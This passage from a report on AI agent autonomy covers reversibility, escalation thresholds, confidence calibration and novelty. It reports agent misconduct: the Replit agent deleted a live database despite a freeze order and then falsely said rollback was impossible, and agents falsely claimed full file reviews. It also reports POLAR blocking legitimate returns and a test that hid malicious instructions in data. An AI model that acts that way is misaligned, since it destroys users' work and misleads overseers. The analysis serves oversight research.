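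The labels were least reliable in R1, the class that matters most for autonomy because it is the only one in which the agent may change something and tell people afterwards, without approval or an agreed budget. The review covered all 31 tools labelled R1 and kept the label for one. It moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. If these stricter ratings are right, almost no tool in the registry that changes anything can guarantee exact restoration.

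Vendors' own descriptions don't settle whether a tool's actions can be undone. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's maker attach hints, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into reversibility classes for 481 tools, and for 118 the result differed from their draft label. No combination of hints means "compensable", so every tool labelled R2, the compensable class, was mismatched. For 61 tools, the mismatch would change whether the agent needs approval. Under the hints, 20 would run without the approval their label requires, and 41 would need approval that their label doesn't require.

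### Designing actions so that they can be undone

Deployers can change how reversible an agent's actions are. Most methods of doing this come from databases, where a *transaction* is a group of changes that either all take effect or none do. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the idea to a whole task. The agent's work takes effect only if the result meets the task's conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back the intermediate changes or compensates for them.

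Long jobs that involve other companies can't run as a single transaction, because a hotel won't hold a transaction open in its database while an agent looks for flights. Database researchers proposed the *saga* for such cases in 1987. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga divides the job into small transactions and pairs each with an operation that undoes its side effects. If an agent books a hotel and a flight and then can't pay for the car, it cancels the flight and the hotel. The paper criticises SagaLLM, an earlier system for agents, for relying on a language model to find the right cancelling operation and its inputs. A model that has just made a mistake may make another while repairing it.

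Some steps cannot be cancelled by a later action. *Cordon* (2026) lets the agent change local files freely, since it can roll those back, but holds emails, payments and other outside effects until the whole job has passed its checks, so that they can still be cancelled before then. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) instead requires explicit authorisation for any action that nobody can compensate for. It also warns that if several agents have been changing the same data, undoing one agent's work may require coordinating with the others.

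A developer can restore an agent's memory to an earlier point much more easily than they can undo what the agent has done in the world. If the agent has made a payment since that point, the payment remains, and the agent may make it again because it no longer remembers the first one. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, lists such duplicated side effects as a known failure and reports that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any rollback mechanism.

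### The argument for more autonomy

If a company can repair an agent's mistakes well enough, it can skip approving actions in advance and repair only the ones that go wrong. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) makes the converse argument that less repairable actions justify more evidence and more independent review before the agent proceeds. The argument for skipping approval is sound, but it assumes that someone notices the error in time, that someone can undo it, that undoing it restores what matters, and that this costs less than reviewing actions in advance.

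The weakest of these assumptions is that someone will notice the error, because a company that removes the reviewer also removes the person most likely to spot it. An agent can't fully replace that person. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) let agents request a rollback when they think they have gone wrong, but added scheduled reviews by a language model because agents overlook some of their own errors. The combined system, which also chose where to resume and what to remember, raised average success rates on long tasks by up to 6.6 percentage points. Errors outside a benchmark can stay hidden much longer. Anthropic took more than two months to discover the false murder tip in Philadelphia, so a 30-day undo window would already have closed.

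People often don't know whether they can undo an error until they try. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season, and the show could not air. A company may believe it has a backup without ever having restored anything from it. The person who notices the error may also lack permission to fix it, and if the time limit for undoing it expires over a weekend, someone with permission may not be available before then.

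Restoring the data perfectly can still leave the harm in place. *When Agents Act Unwatched* gives the example of a company that has already released software and can't retract it by reverting the file on its own computer. The paper recommends describing undo by its consequences instead of by the command. For the support desk, "the customer can log in again and has lost nothing" would be a better test than "the restore command ran".

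Undoing mistakes can cost less than reviewing every action, because a company pays for review every time but for undo only when something goes wrong. If 1% of actions are wrong, an undo that costs fifty times as much as a review still halves the bill. But the cost of undoing an error rises while it goes unnoticed. Zhai and colleagues define the cost of changing course as the cost of compensation plus the value of the abandoned work, which grows with every step that builds on the mistake. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) therefore suggests that an agent should escalate unless it can keep the cost of reversal within a set limit. A shopping agent could add an item to a basket, which it can easily remove, but would ask before placing an order that is expensive to return.

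### Why detection matters more than cheap undo

The formula for the action threshold can take account of undo. Let L be the loss if an error stands, u the cost of undoing it, and d the probability of catching it in time. A caught error costs u and a missed one costs L, so the average cost of a wrong action is

W = d × u + (1 − d) × L.

The figures in the table are made up for illustration. An error that isn't undone costs $10,000, and asking a person costs A = $10. The threshold is still τ = 1 − A/W.

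| Errors caught in time | Cost of undo | W | Threshold τ | Tolerable errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $10,000 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 90% | $100 | $1,090 | 99.1% | 1 in 109 |
| 90% | Free | $1,000 | 99.0% | 1 in 100 |
| 99% | $100 | $199 | 95.0% | 1 in 20 |

With 90% detection, making undo free hardly changes the threshold, because missed errors account for $1,000 of the $1,090 average cost of a wrong action. Raising detection to 99% allows more than five times as many errors. Each extra percentage point of detection saves $99 per wrong action, more than the $90 saved by making undo free. A company in this position should spend on finding errors before it improves the undo button.

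The formula leaves out the harm done before anyone undoes an error. If each caught error has already cost customers $500, W in the last row rises from $199 to $694, and the threshold rises from 95.0% to 98.6%.

It also leaves out the cost of looking for errors. If checking each action afterwards costs c, the company pays c whether or not the action was wrong, and the threshold becomes 1 − (A − c)/W. With c = $5, the threshold in the last row is 97.5%. With c = $10, the later check costs as much as asking beforehand, so the company might as well ask. The ability to undo actions therefore justifies the most autonomy where errors are cheap to detect, for instance because a test fails or a customer complains at once.

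### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI coding agent from Replit. On the ninth day, according to SaaStr's own account, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent said afterwards it had panicked when its queries came back empty and had run commands without permission.

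The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database. Lemkin tried anyway and reported that "the rollback did work" in a post reproduced by LatestLY. SaaStr says that the false claim nearly prevented the recovery and that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups.

The deletion was reversible, but it could still have become permanent because the person deciding whether to attempt a recovery was relying on the agent that had caused the problem. In the formula, the backup kept u low, but the agent's claim almost turned a caught error into a loss of L. Anyone who depends on being able to undo an agent's actions needs to learn the recovery options from a source other than the agent. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

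The agent could reach live data because the app used one database for both testing and real use. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", and the company began to separate test and live databases automatically. It also improved its rollback system, gave the agent access to the documentation and announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases is probably the most useful change, since it prevents the error without relying on anyone to notice it.

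Rollback on Replit still has limits that users could easily miss. According to Replit's current documentation, *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback removes all changes made after the chosen point, as the whole-file restoration did in Waghmare and Sufi's test. By default it does not restore the database, and restoring a live database is a separate procedure, so a user who clicked the rollback button after a similar deletion would recover the code but not the records.

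### Reversibility as a permission check

Engineers can add a permission check that considers how reversible each action is before letting the agent take it. Waghmare and Sufi estimated the effect of such a check by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. Some runs came from a benchmark of customer-service tasks, and the rest from one that hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. The check paused the agent at every R2, R3 or R4 action. Once the agent had read any data, the check also treated any action that could send data out as R4, unless the destination was on an approved list.

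The researchers compared the reversibility check with a much simpler rule that pauses before every action except reading. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. The check would have paused at that action in all 29 runs, and the simpler rule in 18. The check caught the other 11 because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since an agent can put private data into the address it requests. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reading, the check also caught 18.

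The check did not reduce how often people would have to step in. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have paused the agent 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule, or about 1.6 times per run for both. Saving copies of files before edits removed only one of those pauses. This is disappointing for anyone who hopes that classifying actions by reversibility will let agents work with fewer approvals. However, the replay covers only one model, and it can't show what a person would have decided at each pause or how much harm the pauses would have prevented.

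*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) blocks any action without a recovery path. For each type of work, a person writes rules stating which tools can undo which others and how much is lost. When an agent proposes an action, POLAR searches these rules for a sequence of steps that would reverse it and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse gets its full weight, which reflects the rule writer's confidence. A compensating step gets less, depending on the loss, and an irreversible effect gets zero.

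The score for a sequence is the lowest score among its steps. Steps scoring 1.0, 0.99 and 0.81 give the sequence a score of 0.81, which passes the cutoff of 0.80, but adding one irreversible step lowers it to zero. Taking the minimum makes sense because one irreversible step is enough to prevent recovery. It also means that ten slightly lossy steps score the same as one.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service, running each combination of model and domain 150 times. POLAR improved task performance in only eight of the eighteen combinations. Four of those were weaker models on airline tasks, where the average score rose by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two strongest models did worse on airline tasks and much worse in retail, where gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21. In retail, POLAR most often blocked the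 tools for returns and exchanges, which customers often have good reason to request.

Even the gains may have little to do with reversibility. The airline rules contain no exact inverses, so a version of POLAR restricted to exact inverses refused nearly every change. It gained 0.087 over its baseline, and the full version gained 0.080 in the same set of tests. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown an advantage over refusing everything. They also note that task scores don't measure prevented harm, so POLAR might have stopped serious errors without scoring higher.

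The retail results suggest that a missing recovery path is a poor reason to refuse an action. A customer who asks for a return wants its effects to last. Irreversibility is a reason to check that the customer really asked and that the agent has the right order, and refusing the action does neither. POLAR has a mode that asks the user to confirm, but the surviving records were too inconsistent for the researchers to compare this mode with blocking.

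### When waiting is irreversible

Economists have a separate argument for caution about irreversible actions, which holds even for someone who is not risk-averse. Arrow and Fisher developed it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) for decisions such as whether to clear a forest. The owner can still clear it next year after learning more about its value, but can't use that information if the forest is already gone. The value of the information gained by waiting is called *quasi-option value*.

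Suppose a company would save $40 this year and $40 next year by deleting a set of old customer records. There is a 30% chance that a legal dispute next year will make the records worth $200, and otherwise they are worthless. Deleting them now saves $80, while committing to keep them for both years is worth 0.3 × $200 = $60 on average. But the company can also keep them this year and decide next year, once it knows whether there is a dispute. That gives it a 30% chance of $200 and a 70% chance of saving $40, which is worth $88 on average. Waiting is therefore the best choice, even though deleting the records now is better than committing to keep them.

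The argument for delay applies only when the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible and waiting offers a chance to learn more. If the uncertainty can't be resolved, delay gains nothing, according to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*. Escalating an AI agent's decision to a person is worth the delay only if the person knows something the agent doesn't or can find it out. An employee who sees the same screen as the agent and clicks "approve" adds no information.

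Delay can also do lasting damage. The OECD chapter's example is climate policy, where governments may be unable to recover what they spend on cutting emissions, but may also be unable to reverse the warming that happens while they wait. AI agents face the same problem on a scale of minutes. If a computer seems to be leaking customer data, the cautious choice is to disconnect it, because that can be undone and a leak can't.

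The threshold formula can include this. Let D be the damage done while a person considers the request, which occurs only if the leak is real, and let p be the agent's probability that it is. Acting costs (1 − p) × W on average, and asking costs A + p × D. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > (W − A) / (W + D).

Suppose that disconnecting a healthy computer costs $400 in lost work, asking a person first costs $10, and a real leak does $20,000 of damage during the wait. The agent should disconnect the computer without asking if it is at least 2% confident that the leak is real. If waiting did no damage, it would need to be 97.5% confident. The calculation assumes that disconnection stops the leak at once and that the person would have made the right decision.

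Taking a small reversible step that stops the damage, such as suspending an account, and leaving the permanent decision to a person is often better than either acting fully or waiting. Such a step still needs a check for anything that will expire before the person decides. If an agent holds a customer's payment for review on the last day of an insurance policy, the customer may lose cover, and releasing the payment the next morning won't necessarily restore it.

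## Model confidence: what the system's own estimate can decide

The formulas so far assume that p, the probability that an agent's action is right, is known. In practice, someone has to estimate it from the model or from its past results, and the estimate can be badly wrong. If an agent needs 99% confidence to act alone and reports 99.5% every time, it will always act without consulting anyone.

### Where the figure comes from

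Suppose the support agent has to decide whether a customer qualifies for a refund. Its deployer could get a confidence figure for that decision in four ways.

Token probabilities are the confidence estimate that takes the least computation. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token, so the deployer can check how much probability it gave to "yes". But these probabilities depend on wording as well as meaning. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, yet a model that splits its probability between them will look uncertain.

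The deployer can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any model, but the model generates the percentage the same way it generates any other text. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that training on human preferences, a usual step in making a chatbot, can make a model's stated confidence more inflated.

A third way to estimate confidence is to run the model ten times and count how often it gives the same answer. This takes ten times as much compute and is hard to apply to actions, because two different series of commands may do the same job. The answers can also agree and still be wrong, because an agent that misunderstands the refund policy in one run may well do so in all ten.

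Finally, if someone has already checked the outcomes of enough past runs, the deployer can train a separate predictor on them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) used simple statistical classifiers to detect runs in which an agent wrongly reported success. The classifiers did about as well as larger neural networks and ran 3,300 times faster than a language model acting as judge.

No single way of measuring a model's confidence is always best. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, found that a small model's token probabilities predicted success better than its stated percentages in three test environments. After the model was trained to improve its stated percentages, they became the better predictor.

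An agent's statement that it has finished is not a confidence estimate. The Tara Research Team (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files. The agent did not read every file in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those runs its final report claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything. A deployer who treats "done" as a sign of high confidence will accept a lot of unfinished work.

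### From one step to a whole task

Confidence can be high for each step of a task but low for the task as a whole. If an agent takes 50 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

Real steps are seldom independent, so multiplying the confidence estimates for each step can give a figure that is too low or too high for the whole task. Lin and colleagues prove this with an agent that takes two steps, each of which succeeds half the time. The agent correctly states 50% for each step, and the product is 25%. But suppose one coin toss decides both steps. If both succeed on heads and fail on tails, the task succeeds half the time. If only the first succeeds on heads and only the second on tails, the task never succeeds. On the support desk the first pattern is probably more common, because finding the right customer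 record helps every later step.

A deployer can avoid the multiplication by asking the agent for the probability that the whole task will succeed, but this estimate can go from too low to too high as the task goes on. Lin and colleagues had the open model Qwen2.5-32B answer 300 questions that required looking up several articles, and asked it at each step how likely its final answer was to be right. The estimates were on average 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high by the sixth. A single correction fitted to all the steps reduced the average error but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

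In an August 2026 repeat of the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, answered 72% of the questions correctly, compared with Qwen's 66%, but was overconfident at every step. The gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate averaged about 25 points across all steps, twice Qwen's. Overconfidence late in a task is a particular problem for setting autonomy, because that is often when an agent sends an email or makes a payment.

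### Calibration and discrimination

A system's confidence estimates can be good in two ways, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. Discrimination is how well the estimates give higher confidence to attempts that succeed than to those that fail. Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

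The table shows three imaginary agents. Each attempts 100 tasks and succeeds on 35.

| Agent | What it states | Average stated confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% on every task | 35% | 0.50 |
| B | 95% on the 35 successes, 75% on the 65 failures | 82% | 1.00 |
| C | 80% on 25 tasks (20 succeed), 20% on 75 tasks (15 succeed) | 35% | 0.75 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't show which tasks to check. Agent B is overconfident by 47 points, but anyone who has seen its record knows to trust its work when it reports 95% confidence and check it when it reports 75%. If agents may act alone only when they report at least 70% confidence, A asks about every task, B never asks and fails 65 times, and Agent C acts alone on 25 tasks and fails on 5 of them.

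Poor calibration is much easier to repair than poor discrimination. B's deployer can use B's track record to replace "95%" with 100% and "75%" with 0%. Relabelling can't help A, because A reports the same figure every time. A buyer whose vendor advertises a "calibrated" agent should therefore also ask how well it discriminates.

### Which cases to hand over

The action threshold τ is a form of Chow's rule (1970) for classifiers that may decline to answer. If the loss from declining is a fraction λ of the loss from an error, the classifier should decline whenever its confidence is below 1 − λ. This threshold equals τ when λ = A/W.

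Chow's rule treats declining as having a fixed cost, which amounts to assuming that the person who takes over is always right. *Learning to defer*, a method from 2018, drops this assumption and hands over a case only when the person is likely to do enough better to justify the cost of asking. Let h be the probability that the person decides correctly. Asking then costs A + (1 − h) × W instead of A, while acting still costs (1 − p) × W, so asking is cheaper when

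(h − p) × W > A.

The next table applies this to three made-up cases, with W = $100 and A = $10.

| Case | Agent right (p) | Employee right (h) | Errors avoided by asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a delivery slot for a customer nobody can reach | 50% | 55% | $5 | Agent decides |
| Apply an exception that a manager agreed by phone | 70% | 98% | $28 | Hand over |
| Apply the standard refund rule | 95% | 99% | $4 | Agent decides |

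The agent is least confident about the delivery slot, but the employee can only guess too. Chow's rule, with its 90% threshold, would hand both the slot and the exception to the employee. If the employee had time for only one case, sorting by confidence would wrongly select the slot over the exception.

Low confidence also doesn't show where the agent could get help. If a customer with two accounts writes "cancel my account", the agent should ask the customer, because an employee wouldn't know which account the customer meant. If the agent doesn't know a company rule, the customer can't help, but an employee or a search might. Lin and colleagues argue that a single confidence score isn't enough to choose the right response because it combines ambiguity in the request with missing knowledge.

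*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a similar rule for a small model that can hand its work over to a larger one partway through an answer. The small model should hand over more readily when the larger one is reliable and when a lot of costly work remains. Shaikh also proves an upper limit on the extra cost of using an imperfect confidence estimate, and this limit grows with the estimate's calibration error. The paper concludes that improving the estimate matters more than devising a cleverer hand-over rule, and that the most damaging cases are those where the model is "confidently wrong". A first trial on a pair of small coding models confirmed two of the theory's three predictions.

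### A test on 100 coding tasks

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents can predict their own success. The researchers randomly selected 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which a typical solution changes 107 lines of code across four files. Three models each attempted every task. A second agent running on the same model then estimated the probability that the attempt would pass the benchmark's tests. It could read the code but not run those tests.

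In one of several conditions, the assessing agent saw only the task and the existing code, before any attempt. In another, it also saw the finished change, or patch, and judged whether it was correct. In a third, it had to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate. The figures in brackets are AUROC scores.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted before the attempt | Predicted after reviewing the patch | Predicted after looking for bugs |
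|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

After an ordinary review, all three models overestimated their success rate by at least 34 percentage points. Their estimates also distinguished poorly between working and broken patches. Most of Gemini's estimates were close to 100% whether or not the patch worked, so a company that automatically accepted patches with estimates above 95% would have accepted mostly broken code.

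All three models were slightly better at distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones before the attempt than after reviewing the patch, although the differences are small enough to be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch raises the reviewing model's confidence. On one task, the model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it didn't know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a patch whose logic seemed sound, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

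The researchers also asked for estimates partway through each attempt. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. Its confidence fell more in successful attempts (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points), so a deployer who stopped the runs with the steepest falls would have stopped slightly too many successful ones. Gemini was an exception, because its discrimination improved from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first estimate and the last.

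Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. Ordinary reviews gave 72% of failed patches a confidence of at least 70%, compared with 45% for bug searches. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave 85% to a one-line fix that added a field to a search. The bug-hunting reviewer correctly found that a later function would leave the field out of the results, and gave the patch 25%.

For GPT, however, the bug search lowered confidence by about the same amount on good patches (11 points) as on bad ones (12 points). The deployer could have lowered the estimates without a second review, and a simple statistical correction of GPT's original estimates calibrated them much better than the bug search did. The corrected estimates would still be poor at distinguishing good patches from bad ones, which leaves the deployer with something close to agent A. Gemini's confidence fell 18 points on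 bad patches and 5 on good ones, and Claude's fell 16 and 8, so the search seems to have found real faults, though neither difference was statistically significant. The search cost $0.52 a task instead of $0.23, which is cheap if a bad patch would do serious damage.

Asking several models does not easily make the estimate more reliable. Before the attempts, all three models made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

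The AUROC scores are imprecise because each model succeeded on so few tasks. GPT's 0.62, for example, is compatible with anything from 0.50 to 0.75, but the overconfidence is far too large to be due to chance. The three models are now about a year old, and the test covers only difficult coding tasks, so a deployer shouldn't apply the exact figures to another agent.

### Other models and other tasks

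Models are also overconfident on easier tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks, and every model overestimated its success rate. Most were still better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they wouldn't. Overconfidence tended to decrease across successive Claude models, but not across the GPT or Llama models.

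*Blind Spots* (2026) compared small and large models on command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38. On harder tasks, both models lowered their predictions, but by less than their success rates fell, so the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points. A company that moves an agent to a smaller, cheaper model may therefore get more errors and less warning of them.

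*EmbodiedMonitor* (November 2026) reports the most encouraging results. It tested eight models that judged their own progress while carrying out tasks in physical or simulated surroundings. The models were generally overconfident, but their AUROC scores, which measure how well confidence separates right judgements from wrong ones, ranged from 0.53 (nearly useless) to 0.93 (very good). Confidence separated them better when the models judged how far a task had progressed than when they judged what the latest step had changed. Because the scores vary so much, a deployer can't know how well this will work for its own agent and tasks without measuring it.

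### Search engines and code interpreters

The tools an agent uses also affect its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave a small model either a search tool for factual questions or a code interpreter for mathematics. They compared three versions of the model: one without tools, one with instructions for using a tool, and one with extra training in using it. To keep the comparison fair, they measured confidence only on questions that all three versions got wrong.

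On one set of factual questions, the model's average confidence in its wrong answers rose from 86% without a tool to 91% with search and 97% with search training. The code interpreter had the opposite effect on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, where confidence in wrong answers fell from 97% without a tool to 92% with the interpreter and 87% with interpreter training.

Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, and in their account the model becomes more confident just because it has searched. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the two tools were also used for different kinds of question. On the support desk, an agent that has found a help page about refunds may be too confident, even if the page covers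 another country. The code interpreter helped, but confidence was still very high, at 87%, for answers that were all wrong.

### Training confidence against outcomes

Most models learn to give right answers without learning how often they are right. Developers can change this by making part of the training reward depend on stated confidence. The usual method is the Brier score, a penalty of (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is 30%, stating 90% gives an average penalty of 0.57, while stating 30% gives 0.21, the lowest possible, so the model does best by stating its honest estimate.

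A poorly designed calibration reward can make an agent less accurate. Xuan and colleagues first tried giving 1 point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier penalty. Under this rule, right and wrong answers both score zero when given with 0% confidence, so a model can avoid a negative score by answering wrongly and reporting no confidence. In one small model, calibration improved greatly, but accuracy on factual questions fell from 43% to 22%. A revised reward gave every right answer at least 1 point and no wrong answer more than 0. With this reward, accuracy was 46%, slightly above the original 43%, and discrimination improved from 0.60 to 0.70. The calibration gap shrank from 53 points to 30, which is still large.

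These rewards apply to single answers. Hathidara instead trained an agent's confidence at every step against the task's final outcome. The agent, built on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, did household tasks in a text-based simulation. It attempted each task several times, and its successes and failures supplied the training signal. The calibration gap fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12, depending on the version of the reward.

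Much of that improvement came because the agent learned to predict failure more often. Its average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. Hathidara points out that an agent could score well on calibration by repeating the overall success rate, as agent A does. Discrimination in the first three steps did improve, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

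Hathidara then separated two skills that this score combines: recognising which tasks are hard, and recognising which of several attempts at the same task is going wrong. Training improved the first skill. Even at the opening step, before the simulation had responded to anything, the agent's confidence helped to predict which tasks it would fail. Training did not clearly improve the second skill, for which the score was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, based on 20 tasks at most. In another text-based simulation, the agent got better at spotting failing attempts, but only in the early steps.

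If the same holds for larger models, a support company could use the agent's trained confidence to send difficult tickets to employees before the agent starts. The company would still need to check the results, because it could not rely on the agent to notice when it had mishandled an easy ticket.

Over whole runs in Hathidara's tests, the number of steps taken so far separated success from failure better than the trained confidence estimate did, because long runs usually fail. A deployer should check that even a high-scoring confidence estimate beats a step count before adopting it.

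### How much weight to give it

A low confidence estimate can make an agent ask when it would otherwise have acted, and a high one can let it act when it would otherwise have asked. These two uses need different amounts of evidence.

Suppose an agent issues 1,000 refunds a month, a wrong refund costs $200, and a review costs $2. The agent gets 0.5% of refunds wrong, so errors cost an average of $1 per refund. That is less than the cost of a review, so the company lets the agent act alone. The company then reviews the 50 refunds with the lowest confidence, which costs $100. If those 50 include four of the month's five errors, the reviews prevent $800 in losses, and the company saves $700 after paying for them. If the confidence figures don't predict errors, the reviews will catch a quarter of an error on average, worth $50, and the company loses $50 after paying for them.

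Now suppose the agent gets 3% of refunds wrong, so employees review all of them. The agent reports 99.5% confidence on half of the refunds, and the company stops reviewing those, which saves $1,000. If the confidence figure is accurate, errors in that half cost $500 and the company is better off. If the figure is unrelated to accuracy, the 500 unreviewed refunds contain 15 errors, which cost $3,000.

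An unnecessary question wastes only the time spent asking and answering it, unless the delay does harm or frequent questions make reviewers careless. The harm from a missing review grows with the stakes. An agent's low confidence can therefore reasonably trigger a question even when nobody has measured the agent's calibration. Removing a review because the agent reports high confidence requires a measured record of outcomes when this agent, with these tools, has reported high confidence on this kind of task.

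That record needs 299 successes in a row to establish a 1% error limit, the same number as for overall error rates, but only high-confidence refunds count. The company may have to start again if it changes the model or search tool. If it can't collect enough cases, high confidence shouldn't reduce review.

There is a good case for using confidence more freely, because a company that ignores it until someone has proved its accuracy will use much of its employees' limited time checking actions that were obviously fine. *EmbodiedMonitor* argues that even overconfident figures can guide selective checking if they rank judgements well. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are wrong and employees have time to review 100. If they choose at random, they will catch about 5 errors. If they review the least confident actions and the agent's AUROC is 0.9, they will catch about 32, assuming that confidence follows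 bell curves of equal width for right and wrong actions. Calibration doesn't affect this result because only the order of the confidence figures matters.

This argument is convincing where employees can't review everything, since sorting the queue doesn't reduce the number of checks. It is weaker where employees now review every action, because it becomes an argument for removing checks and needs the same record as before. The benefit also depends heavily on how well confidence separates errors from correct actions. At an AUROC of 0.6, which is typical of the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested, the same 100 reviews would catch only about 9 errors. A few of those reviews should still go to randomly chosen high-confidence actions, because employees who review only low-confidence actions will never find a high-confidence error.

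## Novelty: situations outside the system's record

The support agent's error rate and confidence record both come from past cases, so they are a good guide only to similar cases. People use "novelty" to mean four different things, and a case can be new in one sense and ordinary in the other three.

| What is new | Example | Why the case is otherwise ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| The input is unlike the training data | A customer quotes a product code that the company invented last month | Testers have used the new codes, employees see them daily, and the agent's instructions explain them |
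| The tests did not cover the conditions | The payment system stops responding halfway through a refund | The training data describes many such failures, employees have dealt with them, and the instructions cover them |
| The organisation has never done the task | The company sells its first gift cards | The training data is full of gift-card queries, and the vendor supplied tests and instructions for them |
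| The instructions did not foresee the situation | A widow asks to keep her late husband's account open until she has saved his photos | Such requests appear in the training data and the tests, and employees have handled several |

Testers can deal with the stalled payment in an afternoon by switching off the payment system in a test copy and watching what the agent does. The gift cards need a period of close review because nobody at the company knows yet what usually goes wrong with them. More testing wouldn't settle the widow's request. The agent may be able to keep the account open, but nobody has decided whether it should, so it has to ask. The false murder tip in Philadelphia also came from a gap in the instructions, since web forms are familiar to language models and Anthropic's rules didn't mention submitting them. The unfamiliar product code is the hardest of the four for a deployer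 to spot because vendors rarely publish their training data.

### Sure and wrong

A model can be very confident about something it has never seen, so low confidence is not a reliable sign of novelty. If a program trained to sort photographs of cats from photographs of dogs is shown an airplane, it can only answer "cat" or "dog", and it will answer with high confidence if the airplane shares a feature that separates the two. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that no adjustment of the confidence score will fix the problem, because the score measures doubt about which label to choose, not doubt about whether any label fits.

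Researchers tested 14 image classifiers, setting each confidence cutoff so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed, so a deployer who sent only low-confidence images to a person would have missed most of the unfamiliar ones. The same happened with BART, an older language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was right 96% of the time on the kind of data it was trained on, but the cutoff also passed more than 92% of the examples from each of two other collections. One of these collections uses the same three labels for simpler sentences, so some of that confidence may have been justified.

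Familiar cases can also produce low confidence. A photograph of a desk with a lamp, a keyboard and a cup has several correct labels, so a classifier is less confident about it even after seeing thousands of desks. *Position* (2026) concludes from a review of this literature that uncertainty about a prediction mixes ambiguity within the familiar domain with doubt about whether a case belongs to that domain.

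An AI agent has more chances to notice a change, because it reads files, error messages and web pages as it works. But it often carries on as before after reading something unexpected. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in the working environments of three benchmarks. On command-line tasks, agents came across the solution file in 79–81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37–50%. In 97.5% of runs on everyday digital tasks such as managing email, the model gpt-oss-120b saw help text for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task", but it used the command in only 0.5% of runs.

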